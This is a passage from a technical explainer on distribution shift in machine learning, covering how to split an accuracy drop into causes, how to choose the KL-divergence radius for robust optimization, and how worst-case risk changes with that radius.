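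In one test, a model used census data to predict whether people had a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there but only 61% accurate in Maryland. Much of the drop came from step 2. Cai and colleagues had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the states. When they added it and retrained the model on the West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. Reweighting the original inputs could not have fixed this, because they did not include education.

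In another test, the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under. This time the drop in accuracy came mainly from the change in inputs, and reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69% to 80%. In both tests the method found causes that the researchers had planted, which is a fair check but easier than diagnosing an unexplained failure.

Step 2 can understate the effect of a change in risk within a group. Suppose the mix in the running example changes as before and the model's risk on camels on grass also rises from 0.40 to 0.60. The total risk then rises by 0.16. With the group as the input, the three steps contribute 0.029, 0.021 and 0.110. The higher risk on camels on grass adds 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to the risk in use, but step 2 includes less than half of this because camels on grass make up only 10% of S. The rest is counted in step 3.

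When the groups are known and all appear in training, there is a simpler way to split the increase in risk. The change in group shares adds 0.11, calculated with the old group risks, and the change in risk within groups adds 0.05, calculated with the new shares. The approach of Cai and colleagues is more useful when the inputs are complex or some of the new inputs never occurred in training.

### A radius for sampling error

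To plan for a shift, one has to choose the radius δ of the divergence ball. The standard formula for δ solves a different problem from the one most users have.

Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2013), in *Robust solutions of optimization problems affected by uncertain probabilities*, treat the ball as a confidence set. The sample shares differ from the true ones by chance, and the ball should be just large enough to contain the true shares with, say, 95% probability. The rule that describes the bias of estimated divergences also gives this radius:

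δ = φ''(1)/(2n) × (95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom).

For KL with four groups and 1,000 cases, the percentile is 7.8 and δ is about 0.004. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) still builds its sets this way. This radius is larger than necessary for a single fixed model, because the ball allows for errors in the shares in every direction and only one direction affects that model's risk. A KL radius of 0.0014 would be enough for a 95% upper limit on its risk. However, the ball does not account for errors in the group risks, which can matter more than errors in the shares.

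Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019) explain in *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* that such formulas assume the data are independent draws from the distribution of interest. The radius therefore shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but collecting more old data does not make a real change in the mix any smaller. The shift in the running example has a KL of 0.511, about 130 times the sampling radius of 0.004. A ball of that radius would raise the worst-case risk only from 0.1025 to 0.11. Calling a model robust because it was trained with such a radius would be misleading if the concern is a new hospital or a new year.

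### A radius for real change

No formula based on the training sample alone can predict how much the mix of sub-populations will change. The most direct evidence is how much the mix has varied before. One can count the groups at several sites or in several years, compute each mix's divergence from the training mix, correct for sampling noise, and use one of the higher divergences as δ, the size of shift to plan for.

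With only a few past mixes, the largest past shift is a weak bound on the next one. If the next mix is as likely as any past one to be the most extreme, its KL value will exceed the largest of ten past values with probability 1/11, or 9%. Getting this below 5% takes 20 past mixes. The calculation fails if there is a trend, or if the training data came from the same past years, which then resemble it too closely. Each comparison must cover the model's whole period of use, because the mix can drift far even when yearly KL values are small. Past shares also don't measure changes within groups, which were substantial between sites in the replication studies.

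When there is little past data, experts can cap the group weights or give a range for each group's share. Suppose they expect neither rare group in the example to exceed 15% of the data and neither common group to fall below 30%. The worst mix is then 30% cows on grass, 40% camels on sand and 15% of each rare group, with a risk of 0.16. This mix is easy to find even though the set of allowed mixes isn't a divergence ball. The KL of the worst mix from the training mix is also 0.16, less than a third of that of the actual shift. The experts would have been wrong in this case, which is a reason to check how often past mixes would have broken their limits.

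Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, suggest two other options: estimating an upper bound for δ from a small labelled sample of the new data, or trying a range of values if no such sample exists. Their method, which constructs prediction intervals for individual outcomes, also makes δ easier to choose. It corrects for the change in inputs by reweighting, since that change can be measured from unlabelled data, and uses a KL ball only for the change in outcomes given the inputs, which can't be measured this way.

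In the simulation with the largest change in inputs, the KL was 0.64 for the inputs and only 0.01 for the outcomes. A ball that covers both changes needs a radius of 0.65, and at that radius an earlier method often produced infinitely wide intervals. The new intervals, which used a radius of 0.01 for the outcomes alone, had close to the intended 90% coverage. Similarly, if a recent sample shows that the mix of groups has already moved, it makes more sense to centre the ball on the new mix and allow for further change than to keep the old centre and enlarge the radius.

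### Plotting risk against δ

When no single value of δ is convincing, one can calculate the worst-case risk for many values. This table shows the results for the model in the running example, using KL(q‖p).

| δ | Worst-case risk | Share of camels on grass in the worst mix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1025 | 5% |
| 0.004 | 0.11 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.133 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.148 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.170 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.217 | 32% |
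| 1 | 0.274 | 48% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 100% |

One can also read the table from risk to shift size, as with the certificate on α. If the highest acceptable risk is 0.20, the model stays within that limit for any change in the mix with a KL of up to 0.38. The worst mix at that size has 24% cows on grass, 34% camels on sand, 14% cows on sand and 28% camels on grass. People who know the application can then judge whether such a mix could occur.

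The curve also shows when the choice of δ matters. The earlier rival model, which is wrong on 11% of every group, beats the original by this criterion for every δ above about 0.004, so anyone who expects a shift much larger than sampling error can choose between the two models without choosing an exact δ. If two curves cross at a KL of 0.3, the decision depends on whether larger shifts are plausible, and it is worth collecting better evidence about past mixes or a small labelled sample from the new setting.
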